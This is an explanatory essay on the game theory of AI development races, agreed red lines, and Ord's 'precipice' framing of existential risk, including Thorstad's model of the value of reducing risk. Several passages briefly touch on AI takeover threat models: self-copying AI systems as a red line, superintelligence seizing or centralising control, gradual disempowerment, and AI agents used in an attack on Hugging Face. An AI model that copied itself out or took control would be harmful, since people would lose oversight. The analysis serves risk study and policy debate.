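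Suppose AGI is worth $1 trillion, costs $0.2 trillion to deploy and has an 80% chance of being safe. A catastrophe would cost each player $10 trillion, and the second player gets nothing. The expected value of deploying is 0.8 − 2 − 0.2, or −$1.4 trillion, but the expected value of letting the rival deploy is −$2 trillion. Each player therefore tries to go first, even though deploying has a negative expected value. This happens whenever AGI is worth between $0.25 trillion and $2.75 trillion, which is the suicide region. Doubling the cost of a catastrophe would raise the upper limit to $5.25 trillion without changing the lower one.

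With S below one half, the region exists if

D > SI / [(1 − 2S)(1 − π)].

This follows from the two limits above. Tan prints a different condition, which contains V although neither limit depends on V. If the winner takes everything, S is zero, and any shared loss creates the region. Tan proposes sharing the prize and making developers liable for harm. In the example, the second player would need about 48% of the value to eliminate the region, so a token share would do little.

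Players who trust themselves more than their rivals have a further reason to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in how the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified taking part in the race. Someone who thinks their own system has an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's only 70% gains an extra $1 trillion by going first. The gain grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most afraid of AI may have the most reason to race.

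The cancellation depends on assuming that the rival will deploy if the player does not. The rival might instead hold back too, leaving both with nothing gained or lost. In the example, waiting is better than deploying if the chance of that is above 30%. If the catastrophe were twice as harmful, a 15% chance would be enough, so a larger catastrophe does discourage deployment in this case. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a similar result in 2025 for players who choose whether to cooperate before a race begins, and he thinks his own model fits a race already under way. Which model fits AI therefore depends on whether rivals would hold back if one of them did.

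### When rivals can see each other stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask what would make such restraint possible. In their model, two firms improve their technology until they stop for good. Disaster behaves as if the leading firm triggers it by crossing a threshold. Nobody knows where the threshold lies, but both firms know how risky each further step is.

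Suppose another month of work would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3% if its rival stood still, but carries a 5% chance of disaster. The firm would rather stop, as long as its rival stops too. If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, neither goes past the point where the risk of the next step exceeds its benefit, because a firm that stops there knows the other will follow. Firms can therefore still cooperate when they don't know where the threshold lies. The students in Magdeburg chose only once and simultaneously, so they couldn't respond to each other's choices.

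The result changes if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops then falls behind while its rival, unaware, keeps adding to the danger. If detection is slow enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Faster detection rules this out, but each firm would still prefer to stop second. If each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops, both race to disaster, while firms that trust each other a lot almost always stop. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped.

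Transparency therefore has opposite effects in different models. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams make one choice and cannot respond, and the danger increases when they know who is ahead. When firms can respond quickly and trust each other enough, knowing who has stopped reduces the danger.

In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms know where the threshold is, and it rises steadily as safety research advances. Crossing it exposes both firms to a continuing risk of disaster, rather than the certain loss the students suffered. Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms raced and by 10% if both kept to the threshold. If the risk of disaster beyond the threshold is constant and below 10% a year, the firms' combined expected profits are higher when both race. They accept such a high risk because they would lose only their future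 profits in a disaster, however many other people it harmed.

In this model, racing is the only stable outcome when the hazard is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Hidden progress makes pacing harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Firms that know where the threshold lies may therefore still cross it if doing so is profitable and the punishment is uncertain.

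### From students to AI companies

The small stakes in the Magdeburg experiments may make their results look too pessimistic for AI. By the formula above, if the loss had been €95 instead of €15, each player would have gained by buying the last chips even if the threshold could have been anywhere from 100 to 200, provided the others bought theirs. An AI catastrophe could cost a company everything it has, but the company would also give up more by holding back. If the loss had stayed at €15 and an expensive chip had cost €3, the players would have had to know the threshold to within about 5 chips instead of 16.

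Having fewer players does not help in the one-round game, because the number of players does not appear in the formula. Three companies would face the same temptation as ten students. Having fewer players could help over time, since a few companies can watch and respond to each other more easily than many.

Disagreement about whether a threshold exists makes cooperation harder. Every student knew that there was one. Someone who doubted it, but knew it would be at 150 if it existed, would contribute 15 chips only if they thought it had at least a 35% chance of existing. The two failed groups in the first version show that one defector can be enough to make a group fail. But *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none. Warning of a threshold that nobody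 can locate may therefore still be useful.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment that is closer to an AI race. People recruited online played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, "safe" development moved a player forward by 1 step and "unsafe" development by 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more right away, but they raised the chance that the winner would lose all their earnings, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment.

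Players were about as likely to choose unsafe development when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, contrary to what Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and falling behind also seemed to encourage it. These last two findings come from exploratory analyses, so they need to be replicated. Because the risk fell only on the player who took it, the experiment is better evidence about competitive pressure than about a shared catastrophe.

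These participants had little in common with the head of an AI company, who knows the rivals personally, answers to investors and governments, and deals with the same people for years. Those relationships could create more trust or more hostility than existed among anonymous students. The experiments are better evidence of which features of the situation matter than of how likely AI companies are to cooperate.

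### Could agreed red lines replace the unknown threshold?

A red line is a limit that rivals agree not to cross, such as a ban on AI systems that copy themselves onto outside computers. Each AI company now chooses its own capability thresholds, but a shared red line would give them all the same point to coordinate around. Having such a point was useful in the laboratory, where more than half the players who knew both the threshold and the loss contributed exactly 15 chips, an equal share of the 150 required.

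However, agreeing on a red line does not move the real threshold there. The known threshold worked because falling short of it automatically cost every player €15. If the real threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group agreed to aim for 150, each player would still have the same reason to contribute too little. Governments had this problem with climate change. In 2009 they endorsed the goal of keeping warming below 2°C, but Barrett and Dannenberg note that the emissions cuts governments pledged virtually guaranteed missing it.

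A red line therefore needs a penalty that people impose. If crossing it would be worth $10 billion to a company and inspectors would catch half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed $20 billion to deter it. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that do not take part. If the lost trade is worth more than the benefit of staying out, each country wants to join as long as the others do. For AI, governments might deny advanced chips to companies that crossed the line, though this would work only if the chip suppliers' governments cooperated.

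Negotiators would also have to decide where to put the line. If the threshold were equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, a target of 150 would fail half the time even if everyone met it. Only 200 would be safe, but most players who faced this uncertainty proposed less, often because they thought a lower target would be more credible. AI companies might compromise on a lax red line for the same reason. Nobody knows the range for AI, so there may be no line that everyone could be sure was safe.

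A red line is easiest to enforce if it limits something inspectors can check, such as the computing power used to train a model. A limit on dangerous abilities would be closer to what people fear, but tests can miss those abilities, and a company could dispute the results. Negotiators may therefore have to accept a line that is only loosely related to the danger. But they would not need to settle whether a catastrophic threshold exists, because even a company that doubted it would have a reason to avoid a large and likely penalty.

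## What does the precipice picture contribute, and what does it leave out?

Much of the thinking about catastrophic AI risk draws on a picture from Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which compares human history to a long trek through wilderness. In the twentieth century, the travellers came through a mountain pass and found that the only way on was a narrow, crumbling ledge along a cliff. They will reach safer ground if they get across, but lose everything if they fall.

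Ord also uses "the Precipice" as a name for the present era, which began on 16 July 1945, when the United States tested the first atomic bomb (Raines 2020, *How to avoid extinction*). Ord argues that humanity has since had the power to destroy itself without the wisdom to make sure that it doesn't. The era would end safely if humanity reached what he calls existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low" (quoted in *What is existential security*).

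### One in six, and what has changed since

In the book, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He gave 1 in 10 for AI that is not aligned with human values, 1 in 30 for pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. If these four dangers were independent, the chance of a catastrophe from at least one of them would be about 13%. The rest of the 1 in 6 comes from other dangers, including ones nobody has foreseen. AI makes up more than half of the total.

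These were one philosopher's judgements in 2020. Ord returned to them in February 2024 in *The Precipice Revisited* but gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones so heavily that no change in risk was large enough to alter them. He thought climate risk had fallen, partly because scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes extreme warming less likely. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn.

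Ord's verdict on AI was "mixed". When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents trained to beat an opponent, with no knowledge of human values. The language models that followed were not inherently agents, and they had been trained on so much human writing that the remaining problem was getting them to be guided by ethics, rather than teaching them about it. He also thought their abilities might level off near those of the best humans, because they learn from human writing. He worried that the largest companies in the world had begun to race each other, but he welcomed the new interest from governments.

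Both of his reassuring points about the technology look weaker now. Companies have turned language models into agents, and hundreds of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026 he told Wiblin that an AI system's disproof of a famous mathematical conjecture had impressed him. The disproof connected two fields that nobody had known were related. He still expected frontier models to make at least one blatant error in an hour's conversation.

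The other estimates are no firmer. In the comments on *The Precipice Revisited*, one reader put the yearly chance that nuclear war causes human extinction at about 1 in 170 billion, about 800,000 times lower than the yearly existential risk the reader took Ord to have assumed. Another replied that so low a number requires extreme confidence in a single model, since giving even 1% weight to Ord's figure would raise the estimate more than 8,000-fold. The first reader answered that a model deserves less weight if its predictions are implausible. Given this much disagreement about weapons that have existed for eighty years, the 1 in 10 estimate for AI should be treated as no more than a rough guess.

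### What the picture contributes

The picture distinguishes recoverable losses from irrecoverable ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, despite the nearly equal death tolls, because it would also end everything people might have gone on to do. In Ord's image, the first war is a terrible stumble and the second is a fall. Ord likewise says that Covid, the worst pandemic in a century, was not an existential risk.

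In the precipice picture, people can also reduce the danger. A walker on a ledge can slow down, test each foothold or build a railing. Ord's comparison of a 1-in-6 chance to Russian roulette leaves this out, because a player cannot change the odds once the cylinder has stopped. The precipice picture therefore fits Amodei's claim that the risk from AI depends on how developers build and restrict it.

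Long-term safety requires existential risk to keep falling or to stay extremely low. Ord points out that if humanity cut the risk to 1% a century and kept it there, it would survive for another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already existed. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90%. *What is existential security* adds that a constant risk could also be safe if it were low enough. At 1 in 100 trillion a year, the total risk over a trillion years would be about 1%.

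Finally, the picture gives people a reason to act before anything has gone wrong, since nobody survives a fatal fall to learn from it. Ord used to think that people would unite against a danger as visible as an asteroid on course for Earth, but Covid made him less confident. He saw some unity at first, but within months people had divided along the usual national and political lines. Afterwards, Britain and the United States spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. Waiting for a warning disaster may therefore be a poor plan even if people survive it.

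*Book review*, an essay about *The Precipice*, prefers to compare caution about existential risk to deciding not to ride a motorcycle. It notes that Ord also uses the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the world came close to destruction for a week and then recovered. That comparison makes the danger seem temporary, but nuclear weapons still exist, and Ord himself says the danger from them has recently grown.

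### Thorstad's test

Does it matter whether safe ground lies beyond the ledge? Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, shows that the case for giving existential risk overwhelming priority depends on it. He starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, each carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. Let V be the expected value of the future. Humanity gets through the present century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gains v and then faces exactly the same prospects again, which are worth V. So

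V = (1 − r)(v + V), which gives V = v(1 − r)/r.

With a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four times as much as one century, compared with 999 times as much with a risk of 0.1%.

Now suppose that safety work removes this century's risk completely but leaves later centuries as dangerous as before. Humanity is then certain to gain v, followed by the same prospects V. The future is worth v + V instead of V, so the work adds only v. Work that removes a fraction f of this century's risk adds fv.

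Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, because a higher risk gives safety work more to remove but also makes humanity less likely to survive the centuries that follow. If the work instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% a century and 0.5v when it is 2%.

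This matters most for arguments that multiply a tiny effect by a very large future. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a trillion is worth 10,000 lives. If each century instead holds one generation of 8 billion people and carries a 20% risk, the same reduction is worth about 0.04 lives. This matters much less for work that noticeably reduces the risk. A century of life for 8 billion people is 800 billion years of life, so removing a tenth of this century's risk would still be worth a tenth of that, or 80 billion years. Thorstad accepts that some work may be worth doing just for the people alive today.

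He tries several ways of restoring astronomical value, all assuming a 20% risk. If the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.5v instead of 0.1v. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the same reduction is worth 4.5v. An effort that removes a tenth of the risk in every future century as well as this one is worth about 0.56v.

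What does make a large difference is a short dangerous period followed by a safe one. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period a "time of perils". Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then falls permanently to s. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

f·v·[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r·(1 − r)^(N−1)·v(1 − s)/s.

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period, which is at most v. The second term is the extra chance of reaching the safe period, multiplied by the value of that period. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when r is 20%.

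| Risk per century after the danger ends | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for the case of two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, but his table and formula give 16. To show why it matters that the dangerous period is short, he imagines someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend but will have a long, happy life if they survive. That person should do almost anything to get through the weekend. Someone who faced the same daily chance for a year would almost certainly die whatever they did, and might as well enjoy the time left. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* has since extended the model to more complicated patterns of risk and to effects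 that last for different lengths of time.

The possibility that safety lies ahead matters even if it is unlikely. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the best case in the table and a 90% chance to danger that never ends. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 0.1 × 160v + 0.9 × 0.1v, or about 16v. Even a 0.06% chance of the best case would make the work roughly twice as valuable as it is under permanent danger. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to call humanity's survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely. If that is right, the case for safety work does not rest on a tiny probability, although most of the work's value comes from an outcome that may well never happen.

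The reply also argues that even a constant risk might be far lower than the 0.1% a year that some economists assume. A lower risk would make each percentage point of risk removed more valuable, but in the simple model it would not change the value of removing a tenth of the risk.

### Is there safe ground beyond?

Ord expects safety mainly because he thinks humanity will become wiser. He treats humanity as a single agent in its youth, which could acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad objects that neither Ord nor Sagan explains why we should expect this or how it would reduce the risk so much. In his example of unity, a country with 5% of the world's population that began to care about everyone would have at most twenty times as many people to protect. Even if the risk fell by the same factor, from 20% to 1% a century, the table shows that it would still be too high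 for astronomical value. Patience has limits too, since voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

Ord gives some of the missing detail in his interview with Wiblin. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bomber fleets, but each needed proof that the other had done so. Someone suggested sawing the aircraft in half and pulling the pieces apart on the runway, where spy planes could see them. Ord also notes that intellectuals of every kind discussed eugenics between 1880 and 1920, and that they would have expected everyone to practise it once the science allowed. People now have much of that ability but hardly use it, because they came to think it was wrong.

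These cases show that societies can give up dangerous abilities, sometimes without inspectors. They are weaker evidence that societies will give up advanced AI, which could bring far more money and military power than human cloning. They also don't show that restraint can last for centuries. The risk has to fall 200-fold to get from 20% a century to 0.1%.

The book gives another reason, which does not depend on virtue. The stock of dangerous inventions may be limited, so that the risk falls once people have discovered most of them. This would make sense if most of the danger were step risk, but nobody knows how large the stock is. Thorstad thinks future technology will probably far outstrip today's. The reasoning that makes pessimists worry about this century might therefore suggest that later ones will be worse.

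Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's argument that rich societies will buy more safety one of the best available, but objects that its model treats consumption as the source of danger. Most of the danger from AI and engineered diseases comes from technology instead. Technology also provides the protection, and some protective technology is itself dangerous. For example, a system that could push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety. In practice, each country would prefer to let others pay, and politicians rarely look past the next election.

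Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimated the total natural risk for the century at only 1 in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine that had taken control of Earth. Colonies around distant stars might have years to prepare for a catastrophe spreading from elsewhere, but building them would take many millennia, too long for the dangerous period to count as short.

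Thorstad leaves out the possible route to safety that matters most here because it raises too many questions for a single paper. Superintelligent AI might end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of one body that could manage every other risk. Some of Bostrom's calculations about when to launch such a system assume something similar. If superintelligent AI will arrive this century and either cause a catastrophe or end the danger, the dangerous period could be very short, and safety work now would be at its most valuable. But this depends on the surviving system staying safe for thousands of years. Humanity would also have reached safety by giving one person, company or machine extraordinary power, which could itself lead to the kind of permanent dystopia that Ord counts as a catastrophe.

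### Where the image misleads and the book does not

The precipice image allows only two outcomes, falling or not falling, so it leaves out an AI disaster that kills a million people but leaves everyone else able to rebuild. The book goes beyond the image by recommending that society become more resilient to catastrophes in general and work on "risk factors", which make an existential catastrophe more likely without causing one directly. But the book focuses on the long-term future, and a government that based its priorities on it alone might neglect smaller disasters, which the Forecasting Research Institute's experts consider much more likely than existential ones.

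The image also suggests a sudden fall, but in gradual disempowerment people could become permanently powerless without any single step that looked like one. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe covers this outcome because it includes dystopias from which humanity can't recover, and the book describes some that nobody wants but that people can't coordinate to escape. The image is misleading only about how the catastrophe happens, but it may lead people to watch for a sudden drop and feel safe when they don't see one. Ord's later comparison of AI progress to hikers climbing into cloud, in his essay for Forethought, is a better guide to this kind of danger.

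Someone afraid of falling off a cliff might sensibly stand still, but standing still does nothing to end a state risk. Fitch drew on the distinction between state risk and step risk, which Ord calls transition risk, when he interviewed Ord for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. He observed that parents tell children to stay away from a precipice, but that humanity has to do more than avoid falling off this one. The book's example of a constant 1% risk also implies that standing still is not safe.

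The precipice picture gives less attention to the other harm from delay, which is to people now ill or poor whom faster progress might have helped. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to surgery focuses on these people. How much their losses should count against caution depends partly on whether humanity will reach safe ground. Suppose a ten-year delay is as bad as losing ten years of human life, or 0.1v, which is probably too high. If the risk stays at 20% a century forever, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers this century's risk to 18% or less. If the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, lowering this century's risk to 19.98% is more than enough. So two people could agree about how dangerous AI is and how much a delay would help, but disagree about whether to delay.

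### Who is on the ledge?

The picture shows humanity as a single traveller who chooses where to step and suffers the fall. But a small number of companies and governments choose how fast to develop AI, while everyone bears the risk. This is a fair criticism of the book too, because treating humanity as one agent with virtues makes it easy to overlook who is deciding. Ord does discuss this conflict in *The Precipice Revisited*. He says that a single laboratory's research on bat viruses may have killed more than 25 million people, since credible investigations are about evenly split on whether Covid escaped from a laboratory, and he is astonished that so few people seem to mind. He also worries that large technology companies will make it harder for AI developers to stop if they think their systems are becoming too dangerous.

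By July 2026 Ord's case also addressed who decides. He told Wiblin that humanity has established neither the safety nor the legitimacy needed to create superintelligence, so he prefers a moratorium to a pause. A pause implies that work will restart automatically, whereas a moratorium lasts until society finds a compelling reason to lift it. This would give people outside the companies a say, though someone would still have to decide what counts as society's consent. A moratorium could also backfire if companies kept amassing computing power and waited just below the limit, ready to race when it ended. Ord suggests that governments could reduce this danger by restricting the few firms that make essential chipmaking equipment.

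The precipice picture also leaves out how good the future would be once humanity reached safety. In the essay series *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people concerned about the long term should pay more attention to how good the future will be if humanity survives. Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, and a surviving civilisation would achieve only 10% of its potential value. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, but doubling the quality of a surviving future would raise it to 16%.

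The Precipice also considers how good the future will be if humanity survives. In Ord's plan, humanity first reaches existential security, then spends a long time reflecting on what would be best, and only then tries to achieve it. His definition of existential catastrophe might also cover some futures that reach only 10% of their potential, with no prospect of improvement. Ord's order is sensible if people can safely postpone questions about values until the danger is over, but if the first powerful AI systems, or the people who control them, will settle those questions for good, work on survival has to address them too. Work on survival may still deserve priority for now, because it is easier to tell whether a safeguard reduces the chance of extinction than whether a reform will improve the next million years.

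### The picture in public argument

80,000 Hours' *Read the first chapter now* presents the picture in its popular form, warning that if humanity doesn't act quickly to reach safety, "it may soon be too late". Politicians have taken notice. According to Ord, one British prime minister quoted *The Precipice* in a speech to the United Nations, and another held a summit about existential risk from AI. It is hard to know how much of this attention is due to the book, because governments became interested in AI risk mainly after ChatGPT's release, and famous researchers were giving similar warnings.

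A warning that disaster may come soon can lose its force when nothing happens. Ord expects this reaction to *AI 2027*, and in his Forethought essay he also warns that people working on catastrophic AI risks could lose much of their influence by 2035 if the changes they talked about have not happened. The precipice picture is partly protected from this because it gives no date. But people who have heard for ten years that humanity is on a crumbling ledge may reasonably start to doubt that the danger is as great as it sounded.

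Ten years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the risk is lower than Ord's picture implies. If a 1-in-6 risk were spread evenly over a century, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in any one decade would be about 98%. Someone who uses the picture could therefore say at the outset that the next ten years will probably pass safely, and still consider the risk unacceptable.
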